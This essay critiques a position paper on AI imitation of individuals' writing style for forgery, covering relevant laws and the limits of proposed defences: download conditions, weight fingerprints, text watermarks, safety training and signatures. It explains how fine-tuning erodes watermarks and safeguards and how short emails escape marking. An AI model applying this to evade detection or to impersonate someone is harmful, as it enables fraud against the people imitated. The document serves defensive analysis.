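Iofinova and colleagues argue that recent laws offer little protection against imitation of a person's writing. They correctly note that the EU's AI Act of 2024 limits the term "deepfake" to image, audio and video content (Article 3(60)). They also write that the Act prohibits copying someone's writing style only in text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but Article 50(4) requires disclosure and doesn't prohibit imitation. Whoever publishes AI-generated text of that kind must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty doesn't cover a forged email to a friend, because nobody publishes it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a "deployer", so the disclosure rule wouldn't apply to an acquaintance acting on a personal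 grudge.

The paper doesn't discuss Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which does cover private text. It requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a way software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. The Act as adopted applies the requirement from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with it. Even a perfect mark would show only that AI wrote an email, not that the email was forged, because many people now use AI to write their own emails.

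The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a rule against impersonating governments and businesses since April 2024. The rule applies to any medium, including text. It also covers posing as an officer of a business, a term that includes employees, so it might cover a forged email from a colleague about a purchase. It doesn't cover a forged email from a friend or relative. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, but the extension had not been adopted when Iofinova and colleagues wrote.

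Two Californian laws from 2024 do less about text than the paper suggests. SB 942 requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a piece of content. Iofinova and colleagues read it as covering text "obliquely", through a phrase about other digital content, but the law as signed lists only image, video and audio. Legislators later moved its start from January to August 2026. AB 2602, which is narrower still, makes certain contract terms unenforceable when they let an employer replace a person's work with a digital replica of their voice or likeness and don't properly describe the intended uses. It protects performers and other workers, so it doesn't apply to a forger who has no contract with the victim.

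All of these laws regulate AI output, a person's likeness or commercial impersonation. The paper hardly discusses much older kinds of law that deal with the deception itself. The US federal wire-fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over electronic communications, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Posing as a federal officer to deceive someone is a crime, as the Post noted in the Rubio case. Since 2011, California has made it an offence to credibly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud, and victims can sue. That law fits the forged resignation letter very well, whether or not the letter counts as a deepfake.

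The paper's description of a "hazy legal area" is fair when a stranger has trained a model on someone's writing but hasn't yet forged a message. It is too pessimistic once the forger sends one, at least in a place with a law like California's. The victim's difficulty then is finding the forger and proving the case. Most of these laws also don't cover the makers of the tools. Texas recently made it a crime to commit financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but the companies that provide the AI aren't liable.

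### The claim of neglect

The position paper supports its claim that researchers neglect text impersonation partly by pointing to omissions in influential reports. A 2024 Microsoft report on abusive AI content is almost entirely about images, audio and video. It calls for laws against AI impersonation and endorses the FTC's rule, but it doesn't mention copying a person's writing style. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, alludes to text as a possible means of harm but otherwise discusses only fake speech, video and audio. Yet it cites a paper on the growth of text-based scams and FraudGPT, a subscription service for writing them.

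Security researchers had nevertheless considered nearly the same attack some years earlier. *Modeling Coherency in Generated Emails by Leveraging Deep Neural Learners* (2020) studied how an attacker who had broken into someone's email account could use a neural network to write to that person's contacts. It described proactive research of this kind as limited, which supports the claim that the threat was neglected, but not that it was completely overlooked.

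The claim has also become less accurate. Since February 2025, Shi and colleagues, Zeng and Nini, and Gupta and Ishihara have all directly studied the impersonation of individuals, and the UK's AI Security Institute has included the impersonation of executives in its tests. It is now hard to argue that researchers ignore either AI-written fraud or the imitation of personal style. But they have mostly studied the two separately, and no one has measured how a familiar style affects a victim's decision to pay.

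## The mitigations the authors propose and how well each could work

Iofinova and colleagues end with five proposals, which they call "necessarily somewhat speculative". Most are only a few sentences long, so the details of how each would work and whom it would stop have to come largely from other research.

### Passing download conditions on to modified models

Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open-weight models, lets publishers require people to register or get approval before downloading a model. But anyone who has the model can upload a copy or a fine-tuned version without that condition. Iofinova and colleagues want Hugging Face and other distributors to apply the condition to every derived version, and to use automated checks of model similarity to find versions whose uploaders ignore it.

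Licences show what happens when this depends on the uploaders. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Machine-learning licences, which often ban particular uses, survived only 0.4% of these steps. Not all of these changes are violations, since developers may license their own code differently if they include the model's original terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences also loosen between a model and its modified versions, which is the step that matters here. One example is Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement.

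*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders to back up their licences with contracts or gated access. But gated access doesn't currently carry over to modified versions, so protection would have to come mostly from the automated checks.

Such checks are feasible. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and compute how often they agree on the next token:

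μ = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the test checks whether a model agrees with its suspected parent significantly more often than with each of several unrelated models. Across more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, half as many as the Llama models in the imitation experiments. The team mainly considered uploaders who weren't trying to hide a model's origin. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier tests look for a single parent, although a model can have several.

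A bigger problem is that the forger in the position paper has no reason to upload anything. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and sends one message uses Hugging Face only to download the original model, and a person with a grudge can register like anybody else. The controls would do more against people who share models already fine-tuned to imitate a politician, or who repost a restricted model. They would also record who downloaded what, but this helps only if an investigator can connect a forged message to a particular download.

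### Marking every downloaded copy

Iofinova and colleagues also suggest a weight watermark unique to each download. The distributor would alter the weights of every copy slightly differently, so that anyone who found an unauthorized copy could trace it to its source.

One way to do this is to train pairs of secret prompts and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. When the marked model receives a secret prompt, it responds with a sensible but uncommon word. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without making it less useful, and reported that the fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard instruction data. A distributor could give each recipient a copy with different fingerprints.

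Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *CLMTracing* for models that write code, with a secret answer for each user. Marking a copy took fewer than 100 training examples. When they fine-tuned a marked model on ordinary coding data, 90% of the marks survived, compared with none without the features they had added for robustness.

These results are encouraging, but neither team tested fine-tuning on one person's emails. Both methods also need a separate round of training for each differently marked copy, and people have downloaded models such as Llama and Phi millions of times. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. The distributor can give each client a different arrangement of the weights by reordering the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next to match, which leaves the model's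 outputs unchanged.

The main limit of weight watermarks is that an investigator has to examine the model's weights. With this method, two copies that compute the same outputs will write the same emails, so an investigator can't tell from an email which copy produced it. Checking a fingerprint doesn't require the weights, but the investigator still has to be able to send prompts to the model. The victim of a forged email has only the email, while the model is on the forger's laptop. If the police seize that laptop, they may well find more direct evidence on it, such as the forged message itself.

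Weight watermarks would therefore be most useful against criminals who sell access to a model online, because investigators could query the service. They might also discourage people from leaking a restricted model. They would do little to stop someone with a private grudge. Distributors would also have to keep records on every lawful user.

### Text watermarks and the length of a message

A victim who has only the message needs evidence in the text itself. In a common type of text watermark, software uses a secret key to put some of the vocabulary on a favoured list at each step, and makes the model more likely to choose from that list. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured tokens:

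z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of those from the favoured lists, and γ is the share expected by chance. The result, z, is how many standard deviations g is above chance. The usual threshold is about 4, which roughly one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach. The table shows z for γ = 0.5, first for a watermark that raises the favoured share to 65% and then for a weaker one that raises it to 55%.

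| Text | Tokens | z at 65% | z at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average Panza email | 100 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Longer email | 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-word essay | about 1,300 | 10.8 | 3.6 |

A text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold at 65%, but 1,600 at 55%, because a signal one third as strong takes nine times as much text to detect.

In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting the AI Act's marking requirement, and it sets a similar minimum length. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts shorter text. Free-form text also can't carry metadata, the signed label that the code requires for images and PDFs, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) points out. An email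 of average Panza length could therefore go out unmarked. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code also restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists, so the victim may be unable to check even longer texts.

Watermarking is harder with open-weight models. Providers of closed models usually add the watermark while the model generates text, but people who run an open-weight model control that step and can leave the watermark out, so the developer has to build it into the weights instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing methods of doing this and a new variant, using 200-token passages from a Llama 2 model. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, which is far too many for accusing anyone.

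With one typical method, the detector identified 99% of the marked passages before any fine-tuning. It identified 76% after 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on general web text, and 52% after 2,500 steps. When the team fine-tuned all the weights instead, it identified 35% and 22% after the same numbers of steps. None of the methods withstood all the common modifications.

The watermark also faded faster in the subject area of the fine-tuning than elsewhere. A forger would fine-tune on the victim's emails, which the forged message is supposed to resemble. But training on 75 emails would probably take far fewer than 500 steps, so more of the watermark might survive. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a method designed to withstand one kind of modification, but still describes existing watermarks for open models as fragile.

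The EU's drafters also considered this problem. In the first draft of the code, they suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. Freshfields notes that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to trace text without adding any mark. Language models retain the later parts of their training data better than the earlier parts, so a developer who has kept the training order can test a suspect text for traces of that order. The test took a few hundred tokens when the team repeated the last part of the model's training several times for comparison, and several hundred thousand when they didn't. But a positive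 result shows only that the text came from some version of the developer's model, and if that model is popular, a great many people could have sent the text.

Cheating is the harm on Iofinova and colleagues' list that text watermarks are best suited to detect, because essays are long. Watermarks could expose a student who uses a chatbot that adds them, but are much less likely to expose one who has fine-tuned an open-weight model.

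### More safety training

Iofinova and colleagues urge every team that trains and distributes text models to do more safety training, to make it harder to get harmful messages out of the models. They also notified the companies whose models they had tested. They accept that telling a harmful request from a harmless one can require context.

Refusing requests like the resignation and the confession in the paper's chatbot test would probably mainly frustrate honest users. The loan request differs because it names an unfamiliar payment site. Claude's rewritten version leaves out that site and seems a better example for safety training than a refusal, but rewriting can work only when the request contains some sign of fraud.

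Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, found that safety filters did not work properly in most of the models they tested, and that requests for personalized disinformation triggered the filters less often. They studied texts tailored to their readers, so their results aren't direct evidence about imitating a writer, but they give little reason to expect filters to catch the more targeted requests.

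The proposal is even weaker for models on a forger's own machine because, as the authors warn, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Safety training would mostly affect people who use a hosted chatbot, where the provider can also look at behaviour over time. Hundreds of requests for loan letters from the same account would stand out, even though a single request would not.

### Measuring how much text a forger needs

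In their fourth proposal, Iofinova and colleagues ask researchers for better metrics and for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with, for example, the amount of training data. They want to know how much text a convincing imitation requires, so that someone can estimate how many victims of data leaks are vulnerable.

To make this estimate, researchers would first find the smallest number of texts a model needs to deceive readers at a chosen rate, then count the people with at least that many texts in a leak. The first step is harder because neither BLEU nor MAUVE measures how often readers are fooled. The choice between them also changes how many people count as vulnerable, since BLEU levels off with less data than MAUVE.

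The chat experiments in *IMPersona* come closer to a scaling law. When the training data grew from 500 to 4,000 examples, the share of chats in which a model with a memory passed as human rose 9.7 percentage points, or about three points per doubling. But there were so few chats that the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −3 to 22 points. A usable scaling law would need many more judgments, at more data sizes, and separate curves for emails, chats and public posts.

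Such research would help organisations decide which leak victims to warn and give lawmakers a better idea of how much burden the other measures justify, though it wouldn't stop a forgery by itself. It also doesn't require control over anyone's model. Criminals could read the results too, but Panza's figure of 75 emails is already public.

### Policy made with researchers

The paper's last proposal is hardly specific enough to evaluate. Iofinova and colleagues call for "interdisciplinary approaches" to policies and regulations that would protect victims of imitation, but they don't name a law to change, a body to change it or a duty to impose. They do argue that researchers need to be involved for the safeguards to be accurate.

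The EU's code of practice is a good example of policy made this way. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission later reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026.

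*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that the code's drafters accepted that no single marking technique meets all of the AI Act's requirements. The same realism about the technology led them to exempt short texts, which include most of the messages a forger would send. Experts can therefore help produce a workable rule that doesn't help the person imitated. That person would probably gain more from an impersonation law like California's, where none exists yet, and drafting one would take more legal than technical expertise.

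### Cryptographic signatures

Some critics would authenticate messages rather than change the models. The sender's device would use a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature from the message, and the recipient's software would check the signature with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, however good the imitation. Iofinova and colleagues worry that adoption would be slow and that an acquaintance might have access to the victim's device.

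Many email providers already sign outgoing mail, but this signature authenticates the domain, such as a company's, and not the person. A stranger will find it harder to fake a colleague's exact address, but can still use a similar address or a hijacked account. Few people sign their personal messages, and until more do, an unsigned message from a friend won't look suspicious.

The Rubio case shows another gap. Cryptography could show that the messages came from the impostor's Signal account, but not who had opened it.

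The point about the victim's device is correct but narrower. It applies to a vengeful flatmate but not to a stranger running a phishing campaign. Widespread personal signatures tied to verified identities would seriously hinder the stranger. Signatures would not help against cheating, because the student would willingly sign the essay.

### Whether defences will catch up, and whose job they are

Iofinova and colleagues say that trusting defences to follow each advance leaves safety to chance, and the slow progress on watermarks for open models gives this some support. But their other reply, that nobody can recall released weights, is a problem for their own proposals, because download conditions, weight watermarks and extra safety training can only affect future models. They concede in a footnote that developers cannot feasibly fix the weakness they found in existing open-source models. A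 forger can go on using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the kind that passed for a friend in 44% of chats, and a short email hardly needs a newer model. Controls on future models would help much more if those models could imitate people far better, or from far less text. The reply is therefore a good argument for acting before the next release, but an even better one for defences that work whichever model the forger has.

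The authors respond to researchers who say that managing risk isn't their job by arguing that the field now includes companies and that researchers can see dangers early. These arguments justify different duties. Companies such as Meta and Hugging Face can attach conditions to a model, mark its copies or change its training. A doctoral student who publishes a better fine-tuning method usually can't do these things, but can test whether the method makes impersonation easier and report the result. The test can be small, as Panza's developers ran their impersonation study with a handful of volunteers.

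### Checking through another channel

Recipients can also protect themselves without judging a message's style. Before acting on an unusual request, they can contact the supposed sender another way, such as by calling a number they already have. In its 2025 warning about impersonated officials, the FBI advised people to find a phone number for the person independently and call it. A number given in the message may reach the forger. Calling works whether the forgery was written by an old model, a new model or a person. It also works when an acquaintance has the supposed sender's laptop, unless the acquaintance has their phone too.

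The main weakness is that the recipient has to find the request unusual, and a good imitation makes that less likely. Organisations can avoid relying on anyone's suspicion by making the check routine. An employer could, for example, require a manager to speak to the employee before any resignation takes effect.

A forged confession is harder to deal with, because it contains no request and a hurt friend may not want to call. If the friend does call, the victim at least learns of the forgery and can deny having written it. Teachers can make a similar check by asking a student to explain an essay in person, where a model that writes in the student's style is no help.
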